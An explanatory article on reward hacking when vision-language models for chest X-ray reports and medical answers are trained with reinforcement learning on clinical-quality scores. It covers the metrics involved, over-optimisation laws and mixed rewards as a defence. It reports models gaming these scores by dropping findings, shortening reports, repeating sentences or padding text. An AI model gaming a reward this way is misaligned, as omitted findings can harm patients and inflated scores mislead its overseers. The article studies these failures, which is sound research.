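# Reward hacking in language models trained on clinical-quality scores, and mixed rewards as a defence

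## What does it mean to train a model on a clinical-quality score?

Automated radiology report generation uses software to write the report that goes with a medical image, most often a chest X-ray. The software is now usually a vision-language model, which takes an image and a prompt and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to imitate reports that radiologists wrote. Increasingly, they then add reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each finished report for clinical quality and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. Models that answer medical questions are trained in much the same way. The score only stands in for the quality that doctors and patients need, so researchers call it a proxy reward. A model can learn to raise the score without producing better reports or answers, which is called reward hacking. A common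 defence is a mixed reward, which combines two or more scores in the hope that a trick that raises one will lower another.

### One X-ray and its report

Suppose a patient has a little fluid around the left lung. The radiologist looks at the X-ray and dictates: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." (A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall; a pneumothorax is air in the same space.) Real reports are longer, but the proportions are typical. Most sentences describe normal anatomy in stock phrases, and one reports the abnormality. The abnormality may occupy a small part of the image, and *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that misses it reports an abnormal case as normal.

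Much of the research uses *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital, with each study paired with the report that a radiologist wrote during routine care. The radiologists could also consult a summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier scans. A report may therefore say that an effusion has grown since last week, which no model could work out from a single image, and some researchers remove such comparisons before they train or test. The reports also contain mistakes. Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3–5% for radiology reports in general.

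In supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, the model receives the X-ray and the opening words of the radiologist's version, the reference report. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to the word that actually came next. The quantity it minimises is a sum over the words of the reference:

L = −Σᵢ log p(wordᵢ | image, prompt, word₁ … wordᵢ₋₁)

This sum gives every word the same weight. If the model gives the opening word "Small" a probability of 10% and puts most of the rest on "No", that position adds 2.3 to the loss. Giving "is" in the last sentence a probability of 10% because the model favours "appears" also adds 2.3, although the first error denies the effusion and the second is only a matter of style. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction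 as "agnostic to the clinical utility" of the report.

A second mismatch is exposure bias, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. During training the model always continues from the radiologist's words, but in use it continues from its own. After an early mistake, it is continuing from a kind of text it never trained on, and errors build up.

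Imitation is still valuable. A model that matched radiologists' reports perfectly would be as accurate as the radiologists, and Gundersen and colleagues found that strong supervised fine-tuning remained crucial even when reinforcement learning followed. The objection is that, while the match is imperfect, the loss does not prioritise correcting the dangerous errors.

### Rewarding the whole report

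Report generation and the practice of training on a score both grew out of image captioning. Rennie and colleagues wanted to optimise CIDEr, a measure of how many weighted word sequences a caption shares with captions that people wrote. Because CIDEr is a count over finished text, it has no useful gradient, and ordinary training cannot use it. Reinforcement learning does not need a gradient of the score. The model samples a caption, a program scores it, and training raises the probability of every word in the caption in proportion to the score.

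Raw scores make this process very noisy, so researchers usually subtract a baseline. In self-critical sequence training, the baseline is the score of the model's own default caption, written by taking the most probable word at each step. Training makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores above the default and less likely if it scores below. The method raised the best CIDEr result on a standard captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7. In a smaller comparison, training on CIDEr also raised BLEU-4 from 28.6 to 31.9 and METEOR from 24.1 to 25.5. All three scores measure overlap with human captions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the captions described the pictures more accurately.

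Most current work on clinical text uses a descendant of this idea, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule for producing text from an input. For each X-ray the policy writes a group of G reports, and a program gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each report then receives an advantage:

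Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward and supply the baseline. GRPO saves a lot of memory by doing without this network. However, it requires more sampling because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is meaningful only relative to the other outputs for the same prompt.

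Suppose four reports on one X-ray score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 would give the same advantages. Because each score's distance from the mean is divided by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.01 can change the policy as much as a gap of 0.2, whether the gap reflects better medicine or a quirk of the scoring program. In the usual version, every token in a report also gets the report's advantage, so a correct diagnosis and a useless stock phrase in the same high-scoring report both become more likely.

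GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It clips the size of each update, and it normally subtracts a KL penalty, β·D_KL(π‖π_ref), from the training objective. Here π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed earlier copy of it, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the earlier copy's, taken over text that the policy generates. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the earlier copy would rarely produce. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO includes it directly in the training loss, so it does not change the advantages.

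Training settings vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question with a penalty weight β of 0.04. Gundersen and colleagues, who trained a chest X-ray model called RadVLM, sampled 8 reports per image with β at 0.01. Some recent work drops the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics. The RadVLM run took 300 steps of 512 prompts, with 8 reports for each prompt. That is about 1.2 million reports to grade, so the score has to be automatic.

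### What the scores measure

The oldest scores count shared words. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of word sequences in the generated report that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the report is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Later experiments also use GLEU, a version of BLEU for single sentences that also measures how much of the reference the text recovers, and METEOR, which also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms.

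Here is how three attempts at the example report score. The first reads "No left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." It misses the only finding, but nine of its ten words match the reference in the same position, so its BLEU is 0.88 and its ROUGE-L is 0.90. The second reads "Small amount of fluid in the left pleural space. Normal cardiac size. No pneumothorax." A radiologist would accept it, but it shares no run of three words with the reference, so its BLEU is zero (without the smoothing that some programs add) and its ROUGE-L is 0.42. The third copies the reference but omits the last word, so it ends with "Heart size is". It has the highest BLEU of the three, 0.89.

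Such scores measure how closely a text matches one particular reference, though papers on clinical text often call them measures of fluency. The second attempt is fluent but scores zero, while the third scores highest despite stopping mid-sentence. Text close to what a radiologist wrote will usually be fluent, so the scores partly indicate fluency, but a BLEU term in a reward does not directly test whether the prose reads well.

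BERTScore does not require the two texts to use identical words. A pretrained language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context, and BERTScore matches tokens across the texts by the similarity of their vectors, so "fluid" can earn some credit against "effusion". But similar vectors do not guarantee that the texts agree on the facts, because a sentence and its denial share most of their words and nearly all of their context.

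Clinical metrics are meant to compare medical content instead. CheXbert F1 uses a labelling program that Smit, Jain and colleagues described in *CheXbert* (2020). The program labels each report under 14 headings: twelve abnormalities such as edema and fracture, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". "No Finding" is marked positive or blank, and the other 13 can also be marked negative or uncertain. To score a model, researchers label the generated and reference reports and compute F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's positive labels the reference shares) with recall (how many of the reference's positive labels the model recovers). Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers average over all 14 headings and others over five common ones (*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a 2026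 review).

This works far better than word counting on the example. The report that denies the effusion gets the effusion label wrong, and the paraphrase gets it right if the program recognises the wording. But "Large right pleural effusion" gets the same label as "Small left pleural effusion", because the labels don't record side or size. A finding outside the 14 headings has no label of its own. The labeller also makes mistakes. Against radiologists' labels for 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, Smit and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.798, just below a second radiologist's 0.805. The labeller's F1 for individual headings ranged from 0.940 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.534 for "pleural other".

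RadGraph F1 compares the entities and relations in two reports, without relying on a fixed list of diseases. *RadGraph* (2021) supplied 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, and a program trained on them to do the same markup. An entity is a piece of anatomy or an observation, and an observation may be present, uncertain or absent, according to *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022). A relation records that one entity modifies another, is located at it, or suggests it. The program turns each report into a graph whose nodes are entities and whose edges are relations. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the usual calculation, which matches nodes on their text and type and edges on their endpoints and type, computes F1 separately for nodes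 and edges, and averages the two.

Location and size now affect the score because "left" and "small" are entities, and negation affects it too. But every entity has the same weight. On a plausible markup, the example reference has eight entities and the report that denies the effusion has seven. Six match, so a report that is wrong about the one finding that matters gets a node score of 0.8. The paraphrase loses points because "fluid" and "effusion" are different text. *RadEval* (2025), a toolkit for scoring radiology text, adds that the metric can be no better than the program that extracts the graph.

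RadGraph F1 scores are low in practice. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 assessment of RadVLM, gives a typical range of 0.15 to 0.49 and argues that extraction errors keep the highest achievable score well below 1. This limit applies to accurate reports that are worded differently from the reference. A verbatim copy would score 1, because the same extraction errors would appear in both graphs. This is another way a clinical metric can favour copied wording over correct content.

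RadCliQ is already a mixture of metrics. It is a weighted sum of standardised BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity scores. The weights were chosen to predict how many errors radiologists would find in the report, so a lower score is better. The 2026 review reports that RadCliQ agreed with radiologists' judgement more closely than any of its component metrics did. Wording still affects the score through BLEU and BERTScore.

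RaTEScore addresses two of RadGraph F1's weaknesses. *RadEval* describes it as identifying medical entities and their types, matching synonyms, accounting for negation and giving more weight to entities of greater diagnostic importance. GREEN compares the reports using a judge, a language model that grades another model's text. The judge lists the findings that the two reports share and the clinically significant errors in the generated one. The score is the number of shared findings divided by the total number of shared findings and clinically significant errors. Minor errors do not lower the score, and its accuracy depends on the judge.

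Each of these calculations compares the model's report with the radiologist's, without using the X-ray. If the radiologist overlooked a small nodule, the model can lose points for correctly reporting it.

### Checklists for medical answers

Many medical questions have no reference answer, or have many good ones. For these, researchers use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one particular prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) define the reward using positive weights for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid.

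R = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

For a question about chest pain that spreads to the arm, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for naming possible causes, 2 for plain language, and −5 for advice to wait until morning. An answer that lists the causes in plain language but mentions neither the ambulance nor waiting earns (3 + 2 + 5) / 15, or 0.67, where the 5 is credit for avoiding the bad advice. GRPO then uses this score like any other reward.

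HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses the same method for evaluation. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians, and a judge model scores the answers. The scoring differs slightly in that an answer loses points for meeting a negative criterion but gains none for avoiding it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on other rubrics and kept HealthBench as a held-out measure, a score not used in training that can therefore serve as a check on it.

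A rubric is easier to inspect than a single number from a judge because anyone can read the criteria, but it is still a proxy for clinical quality. The policy learns to satisfy the rubric as a judge marks it, and a lenient judge can give credit for criteria that the answer does not meet.

### When the score keeps rising

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality, or while harming it. Gundersen and colleagues saw this when they trained on RadGraph F1 alone and the reports shrank to a fraction of their length. Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point in training, further gains in the proxy come with losses in true quality. Any ordinary metric can be hacked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if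 it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The overlap scores and label counts above do not meet this condition even on three short sentences.

The classic measurement of over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

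For reinforcement learning they fitted this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √D_KL(π‖π_init)

R is the gold score, with the starting model set at zero, and d measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_init. The coefficient α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β (unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty) is how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. As d grows, log d grows too, so the bracket shrinks and eventually turns negative. R peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than the starting model. According to the paper, the formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

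The rise and fall is better supported than any exact equation for it, and how literally to take the logarithm is open to doubt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

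Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. Each point of proxy gain then brings only a fraction of a point of true gain, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the proxy. That fraction is always positive, so true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, and concluded that the noise must have had some other form or that something else contributed. Clinical metrics offer many other possible causes. For example, CheXbert labels omit the side of an effusion in every report, and a policy can learn to exploit that consistent omission.

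Better proxies delay the decline in the gold score. In these experiments, a larger proxy model left α almost unchanged and improved the gold score through β, and more training data helped once the proxy had at least about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues have since shown how the amount of data limits how far a policy can safely move. In their analysis, the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. The sensible limit on KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3 units. Their law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model with an R² between 97% and 99%.

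The KL penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* calls the standard way to mitigate over-optimisation, seems less effective than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done, and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. They added that the result might be sensitive to their settings.

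None of these constants carries over to radiology. BLEU and ROUGE-L are fixed formulas, and CheXbert and RadGraph were trained on annotated reports rather than preferences, so there is no M to put into the law of Aouad and colleagues. Radiology also has no gold model. The nearest equivalent is a radiologist who counts the errors in each report, which is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training, so most studies of clinical rewards use held-out metrics that miss some of the same errors as the proxy.

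## How does a model exploit a single report metric?

Gundersen and colleagues tested how the reward affects RadVLM by training the same fine-tuned model several times with GRPO, changing only the reward. Each run used one of four rewards: BERTScore, GLEU, RadGraph F1 or the composite RadCliQ. They then scored every model on seven metrics and measured the length of its reports. In the table, micro-F1 pools the decisions under all the CheXbert headings, while macro-F1 averages the scores for each heading, which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

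| Training reward | Mean length (characters) | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert micro-F1 | CheXbert macro-F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 53.3 | 26.0 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 59.2 | 29.9 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 61.6 | 29.0 |
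| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 59.2 | 29.8 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 48.8 | 22.8 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and made the model worse on every other metric. CheXbert micro-F1 fell from 49.0 to 34.1 and GREEN from 29.1 to 23.5. Gundersen and colleagues read this as a strong sign of reward hacking.

The other three rewards improved all seven metrics. Two of them, BERTScore and GLEU, are single general-purpose text scores with no medical content, so training on one metric does not always lead to hacking. GREEN can rise with report length, so its gains call for some caution. But CheXbert micro-F1 also rose by about 7 points in both runs, while report length hardly changed.

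The RadGraph F1 result is unusual for a case of hacking. Normally the proxy climbs while quality falls, but here the proxy rose by only 1.1 points, while each of the other rewards raised it by at least 4.9. This may be partly because Gundersen and colleagues rewarded one variant of RadGraph F1, the complete score, but reported another, the partial score. The score they trained on may have risen much more than the table suggests. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes three variants. The simple score matches entities on their text and label. The partial score also checks whether an entity has outgoing relations, and the complete score also checks the type of each relation and the entity it points to.

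The policy may also have settled on short reports too early. If they scored slightly better early in training, the policy would soon have stopped sampling the longer reports from which it could have learned to score higher. The RadCliQ model wrote fuller reports with a far higher partial score, and its complete score would probably have been higher too. If so, short reports were a poor solution even under the reward used to train the policy.

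### Leaving findings out

It is not obvious how deleting text can raise an F1 score, since F1 includes recall. Let m be the number of matching entities, g the number in the generated report and r the number in the reference. Then

F1 = 2m / (g + r)

Suppose the model considers adding one more entity, which has probability p of matching. The expected score becomes 2(m + p) / (g + r + 1), treating the other matches as fixed. This is higher than before only if

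p > m / (g + r) = F1 / 2

If the rest of a report has a RadGraph F1 of 0.6, adding an entity raises the expected score only if it matches more than 30% of the time. Suppose the model gives an effusion a 40% chance of being present and, when there is one, has a 50% chance of describing it in the radiologist's terms. The entities then match 20% of the time, so mentioning the effusion lowers the expected score. Training on RadGraph F1 therefore teaches the model to leave it out, although few doctors would want a report to omit a finding with a 40% chance of being present.

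The complete variant probably makes this worse. Stricter matching lowers both sides of the inequality, because entities match less often and the rest of the report has a lower F1. But a stock negative such as "no pneumothorax" has standard wording and few relations, so it will usually still match. A finding with a size, a side and a location has several relations to get wrong, so the model would drop findings first. This is an inference from the formula, and Gundersen and colleagues did not test it.

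Their scores fit this explanation. Under the RadGraph reward, macro-F1 fell by 40% and micro-F1 by 30%, as one would expect if the policy dropped rare findings more readily than common ones. However, the report lengths and scores are the only evidence, because the team did not count which statements disappeared.

Shorter reports are not always worse. Training on RadCliQ, which includes RadGraph F1, also cut report length, from 207 to 171 characters, but the resulting model had the best CheXbert micro-F1 of all. When Gundersen and colleagues applied RadCliQ to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with no radiology fine-tuning, its initially long reports became shorter within a few steps. They attribute this to the reward discouraging unwanted statements. A drop in length is therefore a useful warning sign, but other metrics are needed to tell whether the model deleted padding or diagnoses.

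### Keyword strings and repeated sentences

RadGraph F1 also does not directly measure grammar. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) illustrates the consequence with two candidate reports for a normal X-ray. The reference report describes clear lungs, a normal-sized heart and intact bones, and rules out effusion and pneumonia. One candidate makes the same points in good English, but calls the cardiac silhouette "unremarkable" and uses "osseous" where the reference has "bony". The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues that way.

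The keyword string gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.750 and the readable report gets 0.500. BLEU reverses the ranking, with 0.029 for the string and 0.167 for the report. The readable report loses points for its synonyms. The string repeats the reference's nouns, and the repetition evidently lowers its score only a little.

Guo and colleagues call this reward inversion and warn that it encourages a policy to give up readable prose for a higher score. They do not say that a model produced the string, and it looks like a person made it up to illustrate the problem. The example shows that the metric can rank nonsense above a good report, but not that training leads a model to write nonsense. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Gundersen and colleagues report a trained model that did so.

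Keyword strings are probably rare in practice because GRPO can reinforce only the text that the policy samples. A model fine-tuned on radiologists' prose will almost never sample "lungs lungs clear clear", and the KL penalty discourages such text. But the model often skips a sentence by chance. This would explain why RadVLM shortened its reports instead of filling them with keywords, though this is a conjecture. A weaker penalty or a longer run might lead the model to produce stranger text.

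Repetition appeared in models trained in an earlier experiment, which tried to solve the synonym problem. Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, built a reward on CXR-BERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical abstracts, clinical notes and radiology reports. CXR-BERT turns a whole report into a single vector, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the generated and reference reports. It is close to 1 when the reports have similar content.

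CXR-BERT and the RadGraph reward scored variations of a sentence describing an opacity in the right lower lobe, possibly due to pneumonia. A faithful paraphrase scored 0.99 with CXR-BERT but only 0.5 with the RadGraph reward. Changing pneumonia to tuberculosis gave 0.86 with CXR-BERT and 0.83 with the RadGraph reward. The RadGraph reward therefore scored the wrong disease well above the correct paraphrase. CXR-BERT ranked the two correctly, but it still gave the wrong diagnosis a high score, and it gave 0.92 to a version that put the opacity in the wrong lobe.

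Nicolson and colleagues then trained a report generator on several rewards in turn, using self-critical sequence training. The CXR-BERT reward produced the highest CheXbert F1. In some runs it also "moderately increased repetitions" in the reports, which they thought had probably lowered BERTScore, but they give no counts or examples. A likely cause is that repeating a correct sentence barely changes the vector for the whole report, so the reward does little to discourage it. The repetition made the reports harder to read, even though their diagnostic scores improved.

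### Why RadGraph F1 training collapsed in only one study

Guo and colleagues also trained on RadGraph F1, which improved that score and slightly raised the others. BLEU-4 went from 0.118 to 0.123, METEOR from 0.156 to 0.165 and CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.480. (CheXpert is an older, rule-based labeller with the same 14 headings as CheXbert.) Nicolson and colleagues used a RadGraph reward as one of their comparisons. It gave the best RadGraph score of any reward they tried, and they don't mention reports getting shorter.

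None of the three teams varied its settings one at a time under this reward, so every explanation of the difference is conjecture. One obvious possibility is the strength of the KL penalty. RadVLM used a weight of 0.01, while Guo and colleagues used a base weight of 0.10, which their method adjusts between 0.05 and 0.12 for each report. Both teams estimated the divergence with the same kind of formula, so Guo and colleagues' penalty was roughly ten times as strong. If the penalty mainly makes a policy stop earlier on the same curve, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with learned reward models, the small gains in the REVA-PO run could be the early part of the curve that RadVLM followed to its end.

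The 2023 experiment suggests that the KL penalty is not the full explanation. Nicolson and colleagues list no KL penalty among their settings, yet they report no collapse. However, they made only one pass through about 125,000 studies and sampled one report for each. RadVLM's run graded about 1.2 million reports, so it had far more opportunity to find and reinforce an exploit.

Guo and colleagues also filtered their training data by length, discarding every reference report shorter than 30 tokens and drawing 10,000 training examples from the rest. This removed the cases in which a very short report is most likely to score well. Gundersen and colleagues describe no such filter. The REVA-PO prompt also listed findings that a separate image classifier had predicted, and a model is presumably less likely to omit an effusion when the prompt suggests one.

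The choice of RadGraph F1 variant may also matter. RadVLM trained on the complete score, the strictest of the three, which gives the least credit for a finding with slightly wrong details. Guo and colleagues call their reward only RadGraph F1, without specifying the variant, so the two rewards can't be compared directly.

The training losses also handle length differently. The RadVLM objective averages over the tokens within each report before it averages across reports, so each token in a short, high-scoring report gets more weight than a token in a long one with the same advantage. Guo and colleagues weight every token equally. But the RadVLM objective left report length almost unchanged with BERTScore and GLEU as rewards, so at most it amplified a preference for short reports that came from RadGraph F1.

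The most important difference may be how each team chose the model to keep. Nicolson and colleagues tested theirs ten times during the pass and kept the version with the best CheXbert macro-F1 on validation data. REVA-PO regularly resets the policy to the version with the best validation score, which is made up mostly of text-overlap metrics. Either rule would discard a policy that had started to drop findings. Gundersen and colleagues describe a fixed run of 300 steps and no comparable rule. If selection is the explanation, RadGraph F1 may have been equally exploitable in all three studies, with two of the teams discarding the versions that exploited it. This assumes that Guo and colleagues kept the same procedure when they changed the reward, which seems likely, though they do not say so.

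### Label scores and safe normal reports

When Guo and colleagues used CheXpert F1, a score based on disease labels, as the reward, the policy consistently collapsed early in training. They attribute the collapse to the score's high variance. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation X-rays and found that CheXpert F1 varied widely among reports for the same X-ray, both before and after reinforcement learning.

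That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels differences in spread. The coarseness of the score seems a more plausible cause. Missing one positive label lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 if the reference has two, and to 0 if it has only one. A single word can therefore determine which reports the policy learns from, and when all four reports get the same labels, the score gives it nothing to learn. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* and prioritise X-rays on which the model's sampled diagnoses disagree.

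It is also unclear whether the collapse was reward hacking, because Guo and colleagues give no reward curve for CheXpert F1. Hacking would have raised CheXpert F1 while the reports deteriorated, whereas in ordinary training instability the reward falls along with report quality. Their curve for training on BLEU-4 without a KL penalty shows such instability, with rewards dropping towards zero early in the run.

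Training on a label score does not inevitably cause collapse either. Lu and colleagues used CheXbert F1 as the only reward in the first phase of training, then added a small BLEU term in the second phase to improve fluency. Their full method reached an F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR. It also gave extra weight to diagnostically important words, so this result does not isolate the effect of the label score. But a policy that had collapsed in the first phase would be unlikely to reach that F1.

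A policy can also default to safe, normal-sounding reports. Most X-rays in the training data show little or nothing wrong, so "no abnormality" is often right. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can maximise its expected reward by writing this every time. That holds for a model that cannot tell one X-ray from another, since its best option is the answer that is most often correct, but a model that can recognise an effusion would score higher by reporting it.

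Their experiment fits this narrower version. They applied GRPO to a general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model without radiology fine-tuning, and it often produced generic "no finding" statements. Its CheXbert micro-F1 was 0.138, compared with 0.514 for the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. Once most reports in a group have the same content, their rewards are nearly equal and the policy has little to learn from, so training stalls. After two epochs of fine-tuning, GRPO reached 0.478. A version that did not divide by the standard deviation or by report length reached 0.547.

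The reward was the sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro-F1 and RaTEScore, so this is not evidence about a single metric. If anything, it is more worrying, because a normal report can score tolerably well on all three at once. But Zhang and colleagues do not give the untrained model's score, so reinforcement learning may have caused the low figures or merely failed to raise them.

The same retreat did not happen when Gundersen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on RadCliQ without radiology fine-tuning. CheXbert micro-F1 rose from 35.3 to 47.4, but macro-F1 rose only from 20.4 to 22.3, so most of the improvement must have come from the more common headings. That model was also larger, at 8 billion parameters, and started from a better position. Together, the two experiments suggest the starting model's ability to recognise abnormalities matters at least as much as the choice of reward.

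### When a crude score works

Guo and colleagues eventually chose BLEU-4 as their reward. It worked better than RadGraph F1 on almost everything they measured, although it seems a strange choice for a clinical task. BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.143, as expected for the rewarded metric. CheXpert F1, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.474 to 0.506, with gains in both precision and recall, and RadGraph F1 rose from 0.220 to 0.246. The GLEU result from RadVLM, a different model built by a different team, is consistent with these findings.

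One reason may be that overlap scores respond to nearly every word. If the policy drops a sentence, it loses the matching words and may incur the penalty for short text. If it scrambles the words, it breaks the longer matching sequences. The exploits that work on RadGraph F1 therefore tend to lower BLEU. Overlap scores also have serious faults, such as giving a high mark to a report that denies the only finding, but their effect on training depends on how they rank the reports the policy samples.

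Guo and colleagues took the four sampled reports for each validation X-ray and calculated every report's advantage twice, once from BLEU-4 and once from CheXpert F1. The two advantages had the same sign, and so pushed the policy the same way, for 75.6% of reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% after it. The same report scored highest on both metrics in 61.9% of groups before training and 78.2% after it.

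BLEU-4 agreed with the labels on three reports in four, which is enough to explain why training on it improved the diagnoses on average. For roughly one report in four, BLEU-4 did not push the report in the direction the labels favoured.

The rise after training is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked, but their formulas do not treat ties separately, so a group of four identical reports counts as perfect agreement. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's samples more alike, and that alone could raise both figures. The improvement in CheXpert F1 does not depend on how ties are counted, so it is better evidence that BLEU-4 was a useful reward here.

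## How does a model exploit an AI judge or a clinical checklist?

A language model used as a judge can match "fluid around the lung" to "pleural effusion", so it avoids RadGraph F1's trouble with synonyms. But it may miss repetition, or give credit for advice that an answer only hints at, and training then reinforces the text that earned the credit. Training on judges has mostly made text too long, whereas training on RadGraph F1 made RadVLM's reports too short.

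### How GREEN lengthened radiology reports

GREEN, the judge-based score for radiology reports, works well on reports not optimised for it. In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a much smaller model to produce the same analysis. This model sorts errors into six types: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, and comparisons with earlier scans that the report invents or omits. They tested it on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The strength of GREEN's correlation with the radiologists' counts was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for RadGraph F1. The radiologists' own counts correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.64.

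The GREEN score is m / (m + e), where m is the number of matched findings and e is the number of clinically significant errors. A report with three matches and two errors scores 0.60. If one of the errors is a missed effusion, reporting it turns the error into a match and raises the score to 0.80. Adding any other match without fixing either error still raises the score to 0.67. A model could do this by repeating "no pneumothorax" if the judge counted it again, and the formula has no penalty for length. Such padding only helps reports with significant errors, because a report without them already scores 1.

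In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the GREEN score to train CheXagent, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters. They sampled four reports from the model for each of about 80,000 training examples, then labelled the highest-scoring report "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen report relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

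The chosen reports were about 7% longer than the rejected ones, at 56.3 words against 52.7. Yet the DPO model with the best GREEN score wrote 140.2 words on average, up from 55.8 before training. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. Four other preference-training methods also lengthened the reports, to between 63.1 and 111.5 words. Hein and colleagues read a sample and found that most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, word for word or in a different form.

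Their remedy was a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(words in report / words in reference, 1)

LC-GREEN halves the GREEN score of a report twice as long as the reference. Generating new preference pairs with LC-GREEN would have taken too many resources, so the team used it only to choose among training settings. This alone shortened the DPO model's reports to 68.7 words and those of the other four models to between 53.5 and 63.1. The same preference pairs can therefore produce padded or fairly concise reports, depending on how strongly the model is trained on them and which version the researchers keep. However, a model can still pad a terse report up to the length of the reference without penalty.

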